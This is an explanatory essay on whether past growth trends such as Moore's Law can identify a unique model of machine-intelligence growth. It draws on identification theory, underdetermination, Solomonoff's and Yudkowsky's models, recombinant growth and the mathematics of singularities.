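# Whether historical trends can identify a unique model of intelligence growth

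## What does it take for a historical record to pick out one model of growth?

Forecasts of how fast machine intelligence will grow are usually based on a record of past growth. A forecaster fits a mathematical model to past values of some quantity, such as computer speed or hominid brain size, and extends the model into the future. Several models can often fit the same record, and they can lead to very different forecasts.

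Suppose that computer speed has doubled every two years, roughly the pattern of Moore's Law, the long and regular improvement of computer chips. One forecaster extends the trend and expects computers to be four times as fast in four years. Another considers the researchers who produce the improvement, as the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did in a 1985 model described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems take over the research behind Moore's Law. Each doubling of computer speed then also doubles the researchers' speed, which halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so the modelled speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

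The first forecaster assumes that a doubling takes two calendar years. The second assumes that it takes two years of a human researcher's thinking, which a faster researcher could finish sooner. Both forecasts fit every past observation, because all the researchers in the record were human and thought at human speed. What must a record contain, and what must a forecaster assume, to leave only one model of growth?

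### Abstractions, growth laws and the intelligence explosion

Each of these forecasters uses an abstraction, a description that keeps some features of a process and drops the rest to make different events comparable. Underconstraint occurs when the available data fit more than one abstraction. A growth law is an abstraction written as an equation that gives a quantity's growth rate from its current level or from its causes. Extrapolation means using a growth law outside the range of the data that support it.

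The most disputed form of growth is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The argument gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't establish how fast it would happen. The steps from one machine to the next might grow or shrink, and improvement might eventually stop.

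In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. Yudkowsky returned to the evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People on different sides had cited hominid evolution, Moore's Law and the progress of chess programs, but they disagreed about how to interpret each one. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its assumed returns on investment in intelligence as a curve, then say which curves it believes past observations have already ruled out.

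### The power-law growth equation

The usual starting point for such a curve is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity that grows, say the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a positive constant and r is the growth exponent. The exponent expresses how strongly the present level of A feeds back into further growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples it, and if r is 0, the level of A makes no difference. Writing A₀ for the starting level, the solutions are:

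| Exponent | Solution | In words |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | A = A₀ + kt | Linear growth: the same amount every year |
| 0 < r < 1 | A = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r)) | Faster than a straight line, and in the end slower than any exponential |
| r = 1 | A = A₀e^(kt) | Exponential growth: the same percentage every year |
| r > 1 | A = [A₀^(1−r) − (r−1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)) | Hyperbolic growth: the percentage itself rises, and A becomes infinite at a finite date |

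Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 0 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, with r = 1 they all take the same time, and with r = 2 each takes half as long. Solomonoff's model is therefore the case r = 2. Whenever r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. That period ends at the model's singularity, t* = 1/[(r−1)kA₀^(r−1)].

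Hardly anyone who works with these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the matter, researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality at some point before t*, and they value it for the stretch over which it does match. Exponential growth has the same limitation. The standard way to represent it is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

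in which K is a ceiling. While A is one hundredth of K, the second term takes away only 1% of the growth, and the curve is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K the two terms cancel and growth stops. (How early in such a curve one can estimate K is a hard statistical problem.)

The exponent also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of points a year on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for players, which looks like linear growth. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic strength score, defined so that the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by that score, the same programs have improved exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that it is unclear which description is better. Any reported value of r therefore depends on a choice of scale, and there may be no strong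 reason for that choice. A singularity is less sensitive to the scale than an exponent is, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a given date, so does its logarithm.

### Identification

Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate causes from data, and they call it the problem of identification. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counted over two dozen terms for varieties of identification, but Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, give a basic definition in terms of structures. A structure is a hypothesis with every parameter filled in, so that it gives a definite probability for any data one might observe. A model is a set of structures. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for practically all possible data, and a model is identifiable if no two different structures in it are observationally equivalent.

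A small invented case shows what can go wrong. A research institute opens with one researcher and one computer, and doubles both every year. It makes 10 discoveries in the first year, then 20, 40 and 80. An analyst proposes that

discoveries = 10 × (researchers)^a × (computers)^b

and looks for a and b. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 fits perfectly, which would mean that researchers make all the discoveries and the computers contribute nothing. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 fits perfectly too, and so does an even split with both at one half. Any pair that adds up to 1 will do. More data of the same kind would not help, because another twenty years in which both inputs double together would still fit every one of these pairs.

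The pairs give different predictions once researchers and computers stop doubling together. Suppose that in the fifth year the institute stays at 8 researchers but goes up to 16 computers. If researchers do all the work, it will make 80 discoveries again. If computers do, it will make 160. With the even split, it will make about 113. One such year would let the analyst tell the pairs apart, which four years of joint doubling could not do. Without one, the analyst could bring in an assumption from elsewhere, such as an estimate of a from other institutes where staff and equipment had grown at different rates.

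Even before the fifth year, the record identified the sum a + b. Dufour and Hsiao's definition also covers functions of the parameters, which are identifiable if they have the same value in all observationally equivalent structures, and a + b equals 1 in every structure that fits the data. The sum is all the analyst needs to forecast a future in which researchers and computers go on doubling together. Simple extrapolation often works for this reason, without knowledge of the separate causes, as long as they keep moving as they did before. In an intelligence explosion they would stop doing so, since the supply of machine researchers could grow far faster than the supply of human ones. Population and productivity rose together through most of human history, so the economic record has much the same defect as the institute's.

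Even with a single quantity and no competing causes, whether the record picks out one model depends on which equations the analyst considers. Suppose a measure of capability grew at 5% a year when it stood at 100 and grows at 10% a year now that it stands at 10,000. Within the family dA/dt = kA^r, only r ≈ 1.15 fits. Because this exponent is above 1, the equation reaches a singularity about 66 years from now.

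The equation dA/dt = kA log A gives exactly the same two growth rates, 5% at 100 and 10% at 10,000. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this law as an example of growth that overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. The two laws also nearly agree between those levels. At 1,000, growth is 7.1% under the power law and 7.5% under the logarithmic law, and the climb from 100 to 10,000 takes 66 years under the first and 64 under the second. Few historical series are accurate enough to show such differences. But on the date when the measure becomes infinite under the power law, it is about 170 million under the logarithmic law and growing about 21% a year, so the apparent singularity came from assuming a power law, not from the data.

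The essay draws the general conclusion that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, but it still counts them as evidence. An analyst can estimate the percentage increase in the rate of progress when A rises by 1%, and a figure above 1 is evidence for explosive growth. In the example, however, the figure is above 1 under both laws, staying at 1.15 under the power law and falling from 1.22 to 1.11 under the logarithmic one. To tell the laws apart, the analyst would have to measure that fall, but existing measures of machine intelligence are rough and noisy.

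### Two kinds of underdetermination

Underdetermination is the broader term philosophers of science use when the evidence does not settle what to believe. Some arguments about underdetermination apply to all scientific knowledge, and these do not help in a dispute about growth.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, and when the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions may be wrong. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with the orbits of two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that there was another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they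 looked for a planet they called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, and held that one can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of the others.

Nelson Goodman's argument comes closer to forecasting. Daniel Cohnitz and Marcus Rossberg set it out in the same encyclopedia's *Nelson Goodman* (2024). Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", although the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Dismissing "grue" because its definition mentions a date doesn't solve the problem, since a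 speaker who grew up with "grue" and a companion word "bleen", for the opposite combination, would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence so far equally well, the one in the more established vocabulary takes precedence, and people have based far more predictions on "green" than on "grue". Curve fitting has a similar problem, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and adding more points never narrows them to one.

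Some philosophers do not accept that these arguments threaten science. Larry Laudan replied to Quine that it is psychologically possible to hold on to any belief, but nobody has shown that doing so is always reasonable. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the general thesis little more than speculation, based on an impoverished account of how induction works. The outcome hardly matters for a dispute about growth, because if Goodman's puzzle undermines the forecast of an intelligence explosion, it equally undermines the forecasts that the sun will rise and that growth will stay steady.

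The philosopher Lawrence Sklar described a milder condition, transient underdetermination, in which rival theories make different predictions but the evidence collected so far doesn't distinguish between them. Stanford's example is a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination. Looking in the bag would settle the question.

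The dispute about intelligence growth is mostly of this practical kind. Solomonoff's model resembles a "grue" hypothesis in that growth follows one pattern up to a certain date and another afterwards. But the date in Goodman's definition is arbitrary, while Solomonoff gave a cause for the change: machines replace people as researchers. One can look for that cause and measure its effect, much as the institute's analyst could measure the effect of a year without hiring. Still, even a clear result in a test between two growth laws may not rule out a third that nobody has proposed. Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported as well as the ones they accepted.

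A practical problem can still be very hard to solve. No one can rerun the evolution of the brain with one of its causes removed. The most informative evidence about computer speed would come from a long period in which machines do nearly all of the research, but by then the growth that the forecasters disagree about would already be under way.

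## How can a single trend support several incompatible models?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that people find it too easy to invent theories, so anyone forecasting an unfamiliar future should rely on theories that have already worked in familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied in his 4 December post "Underconstrained Abstractions" that a theory may have less support from past cases than it appears to, because other theories might have worked equally well in those cases.

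Yudkowsky used his own forecast as an example. He thought the growth of machine intelligence might include a sudden jump, and had given several independent reasons. He could have given only one and pointed to the sharp rise in ability that came with human intelligence. The case would have sounded simpler and more factual, since human evolution has already happened, but other accounts of the same events would still have fitted. A forecaster whose theory fits the data therefore still has to ask which parts of it the data constrain, and whether the forecast depends on the other parts. Yudkowsky expected this problem to be mild for highly regular things such as atoms and severe for the end products of many interacting causes.

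### Three models of Moore's Law

Computing power is an end product of that kind. Suppose, as before, that it doubles every two years. Yudkowsky gave three possible accounts of what it depends on. In a calendar model, it depends only on the date. In an investment model, it depends on what companies spend on research and factories, and spending has to grow even faster than computing power because returns diminish. In a thinking-speed model, it depends on the work of human researchers, who think at a certain rate.

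The following numbers are invented to make the models comparable. In the investment model, spending quadruples every two years. Each doubling of computing power takes four times as much work as the one before, but companies still finish it in two years because they spend four times as much. In the thinking-speed model, each doubling takes two years of thought at human speed. With these numbers, all three models reproduce the same record exactly.

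The models' predictions diverge if companies freeze their spending. The calendar model still predicts a fourfold improvement in four years, and so does the thinking-speed model if the frozen budget keeps the same researchers at work. In the investment model, the next doubling takes as much work as two more years of rising budgets would have paid for. A frozen budget would take 4.3 years to pay for that work, and another 17 years to pay for the doubling after it.

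Now suppose spending keeps rising, but machines running on the newest chips replace the researchers. The calendar model gives the same forecast as before, and so does the investment model if it counts only money. In the thinking-speed model, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Solomonoff's example, and computing power becomes infinite after four years.

| Model | Spending frozen, human researchers | Spending still rising, researchers on the newest chips |
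|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 4 times the power after 4 years | 4 times the power after 4 years |
| Investment | 1.9 times | 4 times |
| Thinking speed | 4 times | Infinite |

A spending freeze would test the investment model, but it would not distinguish the calendar model from the thinking-speed model. Only a change in how fast researchers think could do that, and no such change has ever happened.

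Yudkowsky rejected the calendar model anyway, because he found it absurd that progress would have followed the same timetable if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips for the past fifty years. During the 2008 financial crisis, he compared it to a financial model in which nobody can ask what happens when real estate prices fall. His argument draws on general knowledge of how research works, not on the record of computer speeds. It's a good reason to think faster researchers would make some difference, but it doesn't establish how much.

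The smoothness of the record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the industry planned around the trend. Nick Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* points out that chip makers rely on Moore's Law when they decide what to develop. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) adds that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the industry's expectations. If so, the curve could have stayed steady even though the difficulty of improving chips rose unevenly.

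Engineers got faster computers throughout this period, but however much these helped, the engineers still thought at human speed, so the thinking-speed model wasn't tested. In a follow-up post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that a doubling time of 18 months would change to 17 or 19, because the computers on the engineers' desks weren't what limited their progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) gave such tools more importance in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He described how workstations replaced drafting boards and automated more and more steps of chip design, while the time to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to less than nine months.

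Forecasters disagree on the shape of the trend. Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 could buy from 1900 to 1997 and saw growth faster than exponential. It doubled every two years after the Second World War, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, instead treated Moore's Law as steady growth of 60% a year, and used it as the best historical analogy for machine intelligence that grows exponentially without an intelligence explosion.

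### When researchers run on the chips they design

The series of two years, one year and six months is a simplification of Solomonoff's model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. He started the clock when machines with the combined capacity of about 10,000 computer scientists would cost $100 million, which he expected around 2025. From then on, society spends a fixed amount each year on artificial researchers, who join the human ones. The model has two equations:

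dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the annual budget, in units that would buy one more community of the original size each year at the starting price. The first equation adds whatever researchers the budget can buy. The second makes the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers, and Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4 so that a community of the original size would halve the cost in four years. Together the equations give

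dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, this is close to the power law with r = 2. Solomonoff calculates that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore delays the singularity by about 17 years but doesn't prevent it.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. They had fallen because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

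Another weakness of his second equation is that it has no term for rising difficulty, so twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. But according to Yudkowsky, Intel had to put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips while computing power grew at a roughly steady rate.

Rising difficulty is easy to add to the simple version. Suppose the budget stays fixed and the first doubling of computing power takes two years. Each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next one takes less time only if it requires less than twice as much work as the last.

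| Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Successive doubling times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.4 times as much | 2 years, 1.4 years, 1 year | Infinite after about 7 years |
| Twice as much | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 4 times as much | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years | Roughly linear growth |

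In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil defended a forecast that amounts to the third row. Yudkowsky had asked him why his chart kept Moore's Law on the same line even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would be what kept the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips would grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to solve problems. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. Nobody has observed the difficulty directly, since the record shows only how fast human engineers overcame it.

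Data on spending can narrow the range. If spending has grown faster than computing power, as in the investment model of Yudkowsky's 2008 post, each doubling has taken more than twice as much work as the last, and growth would slow even if the researchers ran on the newest chips. But according to his 2013 report, computing power doubled faster than the cost of the investment behind it. Each doubling would then have taken less than twice as much work as the last, and the same calculation leads to a singularity. The forecast therefore depends on whether spending or computing power has grown faster, and measurements of research productivity can improve that comparison.

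It also depends on treating a faster researcher as equivalent to a larger budget. A budget pays for thought, but also for factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because researchers think faster. Yudkowsky himself notes that faster engineers would also need faster instruments and machinery.

### Recombinant growth

Sometimes the data leave a whole piece of a model untested. Yudkowsky's example came from endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain improvements in productivity instead of taking them as given. Some of its models treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. With N ideas, the number of ways to combine three of them is

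N!/(3!(N − 3)!) = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6

A set of 100 ideas contains 161,700 possible combinations of three, and a set of 200 contains about 1.3 million. People soon have far more combinations than they can explore, so the number of people exploring them determines how fast the economy grows.

Yudkowsky objected that the model uses only this last conclusion. Any other formula that leaves more ideas than people to explore them would fit the historical data just as well, so the data don't support the assumption that ideas combine three at a time.

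Suppose researchers start with 100 ideas and can test 1,000 combinations a year. There are 4,950 combinations if ideas combine only in pairs, 161,700 if they combine only in threes, and about 10³⁰ if they combine in groups of any size. All three rules predict 1,000 tests a year for the first four years, so data from those years can't show which rule is right. But the rule determines how long growth can last once testing is much faster. If machines could instead test a million combinations a year, and the tests produced no new ideas, the pairs would run out in two days and the threes in two months, while the groups of any size would last longer than the age of the universe.

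Yudkowsky didn't name the work he had in mind, but his description fits Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Weitzman compared producing ideas to cross-pollinating existing plant varieties at an agricultural research station. His main conclusion was that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones. Charles Jones confirms in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that the combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in setting the growth rate in Weitzman's model.

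Yudkowsky was therefore right about how the model determines growth. He suggested dropping the formula and simply assuming that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. But that would lose the formula's explanation for the abundance, which is that combinations multiply much faster than the ideas that go into them.

The same mechanism leads to a very different future when nothing limits the researchers. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a case in which they test every possible pair of ideas and 1% of the pairs produce a useful new one. Starting from 100 ideas, they gain 49 in the first period and 61 in the second. If the calculation continues, the stock of ideas grows by 49%, 41%, 52%, 90% and 219% in successive periods. To avoid such explosive growth, economists have to add an assumption. Jones cites a model in which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl do this by assuming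 that extra combinations gradually stop producing more new ideas.

Yudkowsky also doubted that good ideas are unlimited, and suggested that a model should let ideas vary in quality. The economist Samuel Kortum had built such a model in 1997. As Jones describes it, each new idea is a random draw from a distribution of productivities, and the economy uses the best one found so far. How fast the best idea improves depends on the number of draws and on how common very good ideas are.

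In Kortum's model, the chance that an idea has a productivity above x falls as x^(−β), so very good ideas are fairly common. After K ideas have been drawn, the best productivity is roughly proportional to K^(1/β). If K grows by 4% a year and β is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. Jones considers distributions with much thinner tails, in which the chance of exceeding x falls exponentially. The best productivity then grows only with the logarithm of K, so if K grew by 4% a year, productivity's growth rate would fall towards zero. But if researchers evaluate every possible combination of N ingredients, K is 2^N and its logarithm is proportional to N. If N grows by 2% a year, so does productivity.

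Kortum's and Jones's models both produce steady 2% growth, so productivity data can't distinguish them. Jones found that they differ in how the number of valuable ideas must change over time. In Kortum's model, each valuable idea raises productivity by a certain percentage on average, so a constant number each year is enough for exponential growth. In Jones's model, the improvements are smaller, so the number of valuable ideas has to grow exponentially. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially, which favours Jones's model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the number of ideas per patent can vary and changes in law or business practice can also raise the patent count.

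Patent data are also relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had observed ideas recombining. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that novel combinations of existing technologies accounted for 50% of US patents in the 1800s and more than 75% in recent decades. Recombination is evidently common, but we can't tell from these percentages how many combinations remain untried.

### From a trend to a date

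A forecaster with the right model of the past still has to decide how to apply it to the future. Yudkowsky complained that many futurists examine the past in great detail and then assume there is only one way to apply what they find. His example was *Mind Children*, a 1988 book in which Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the falling cost of computers to predict when machines would match it.

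In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he began with the retina, whose function researchers understood fairly well. He calculated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He then scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that level before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030.

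In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that, on Moravec's calculations, AI should already have arrived. This is fair to Moravec's date for a supercomputer but not to his later date for cheap machines, about 2020 or 2030, which he describes as his forecast. The gap between the two dates supports Yudkowsky's argument better than a failed prediction would, because the date depended more on the assumed price of the machine than on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. Going from a $10 million machine to a $1,000 machine of the same power takes about 13 doublings of computing power per dollar, or 20 years if each takes 18 months. When Moravec later scaled by brain volume instead of neuron count, his estimate rose tenfold to 100 trillion operations a second, which adds only five years at the same pace.

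Moravec's earlier forecasts also changed with the budget he assumed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was in sight, and he expected a supercomputer to take about 20 years, even with the effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on an AI supercomputer too, and turned to cheap machines.

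The hardware arrived roughly as the trend suggested. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. Human-level AI did not arrive with it. Moravec had given a reason in advance: nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for work. So he based his forecast on $1,000 machines, which he expected to be powerful enough in the 2020s. Bostrom's essay applied the same method to the fastest supercomputer, which could perform 1.5 trillion operations a second in December 1997. If speeds increased a thousandfold in ten years, a rate the essay mentions, the fastest supercomputer would have passed Moravec's 100 trillion at about the end of 2003.

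Both calculations assume that AI will arrive once computers are powerful enough. Moravec's adviser, the computer scientist John McCarthy, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were already powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, no one could predict when AI would arrive from the falling cost of computing.

### Hanson's objection

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson asked whether some unrealistic features in an important growth model made the whole field useless as a source of abstractions, or no better than any other source. All models simplify, so a standard that disqualified growth theory for being unrealistic would also disqualify Yudkowsky's models.

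Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that three-way combinations explain where ideas come from. An economist can accept that criticism and still find the model useful, but this answers only part of his argument. Yudkowsky replied that he had no quarrel with endogenous growth theory as such, and thought the standard models might be adequate for an economy that spends the usual share of its income on research. He was asking what happens when research becomes much cheaper, in which case the number of available ideas could matter a great deal. The models' success in ordinary conditions doesn't show that anyone has tested their assumptions about that number.

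Hanson's objection limits what Yudkowsky can conclude. If the historical record doesn't constrain the standard models, it doesn't constrain the thinking-speed model either, so Yudkowsky can't claim support for his own forecast just because the alternatives lack it.

Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's Law would have gone differently if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson pointed to a model of his own, in which productivity rises with practice and computers can do human work. Yudkowsky objected that the model made machine labour cheaper but did not include minds that think faster than humans. Hanson explained that simple economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought.

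Yudkowsky thought that the number of researchers and their speed were too different to combine, since adding people can't speed up some tasks. He argued that with chips a hundred times as fast, one could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many of them, or choose any mixture, so the best choice must be at least as good as speeding up time by a factor of a hundred. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably give speed a different role in research.

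Yudkowsky's lower bound holds only if everything else that research needs, including experiments and manufacturing, speeds up as well.

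## Can the shape of past growth reveal where growth will end?

Forecasters who agree about the causes of growth still have to choose a curve, and curves that are nearly identical over the recorded period can differ enormously a few years later.

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially, doubling every year, reaches 10 after 3.32 years. With the same initial growth rate but a growth exponent of 1.1 instead of 1, it reaches 10 after 2.97 years, about four months sooner. But this second curve becomes infinite after 14.4 years, when the exponential has reached only about 22,000. A logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 1,000 is less than 1% below the exponential when the exponential reaches 10, 9% below at 100, and 50% below at 1,000.

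The table adds a fourth curve, dA/dt = kA(1 + 0.1 ln A), in which the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A.

| Years | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential | Logarithmic law | Power law, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 515 | 765 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 22,000 | 135,000 |
| 14.4 | 957 | 22,000 | 29 million | Infinite |

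After three years, a fairly accurate measurement could separate the two faster curves from the two slower ones if the forecaster already knows the initial growth rate. Usually the forecaster has to estimate that rate from the same data. If the power law starts with a growth rate 11% lower, the curve reaches 10 after 3.32 years, as the exponential does, and never differs from the exponential by more than 7% before then. But it still becomes infinite after about 16 years.

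### Estimating a ceiling in advance

In principle, three exact readings are enough to determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). The logistic curve in the table starts at 1 and reaches 1.998 after one year and 3.988 after two (to three decimal places). The exact values give a ceiling of 1,000. But if the last reading is 0.1% too low, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 499, and if it's 0.1% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling.

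Early growth on a logistic curve depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and the slowing that would reveal the ceiling has hardly begun. For some other S-shaped curves, even perfect early data would not reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe growth that stays exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Under this rule, ceilings of 10,000 and 10 million produce identical curves up to 5,000. Fitting a logistic curve to early data can still give a definite ceiling, but they call the result "spurious certainty" because the precision comes from the choice of equation.

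Forecasts that use past growth to predict where growth will end have a poor record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts also predicted that the peak would come soon, but production kept increasing. A paper published in July 2020 fitted a logistic model to the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

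These errors tend to put the ceiling too low. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs flatten an S-curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and larger errors in the data make the bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, at least where the slowing effect increases steadily as the quantity grows.

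A visible slowdown doesn't settle where growth will end either. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted an epidemic model that included lockdowns to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The curve had already begun to bend, but the fitted range included both an epidemic that levelled off and one that kept growing exponentially at a lower rate. The model gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

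Some uncertainty remained even when Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data from their own model, using settings under which the lockdown failed to stop the epidemic. Their fitting method, which allowed for measurement error as it would with real data, still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown had succeeded. In this model, the same bend can be the start of a decline or of slower exponential growth.

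### When does a growth law reach infinity?

Forecasters can also mistake accelerating growth for the approach to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whose author is Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a general test. Write the growth law as dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

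t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive, since growth would otherwise stop.

The curves in the table illustrate the condition. Under exponential growth, every tenfold increase takes 3.32 years, so infinitely many would take forever. Under the power law, successive tenfold increases take 2.97, 2.36, 1.87 and 1.49 years. Each takes about 21% less time than the one before, so infinitely many take a total of 14.4 years.

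Under the logarithmic law, successive tenfold increases take 2.99, 2.48, 2.11 and 1.84 years. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The hundredth tenfold increase takes 51 days, compared with about a hundredth of a second under the power law.

The logarithmic law is a variant of dA/dt = A log A, the earlier example of superexponential growth without a singularity. Under this equation, log A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially. Ord thinks the equation could describe real research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had preferred the same equation to power laws with exponents above 1 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

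Ord concedes that the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in these equations. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 brings the singularity back. But rising growth rates alone don't imply a singularity. If a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, and the pattern continues, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

A record of past returns can't show whether growth will explode, because the integral in the blow-up condition covers every level from the start to infinity and the record covers only the levels reached so far. Suppose the growth exponent is 0.9 until A reaches 1,000 and 1.1 from then on, with the same starting rate as in the table. Over the first 14 years, the doubling time lengthens from one year to two. An analyst would probably conclude that growth was petering out, yet A becomes infinite 43 years after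 the start. With the two exponents in the opposite order, growth accelerates for the first seven years, but A never becomes infinite.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as a network of causes. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an effect when its cause rises by 1%. Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI systems, which then contribute to research. The total effect on further progress is the product of the elasticities along each path, summed across paths. If this total is above 1, growth accelerates even when the supply of human researchers and computing power stays fixed.

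As an invented example, suppose the direct path contributes 0.4. On the path through AI systems, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.9%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, so growth accelerates. If a shortage of computing power for experiments later reduces the 0.8 to 0.6, the total falls to 0.94 and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change in this way, so they treat a total above 1 as a finding about the present. They add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

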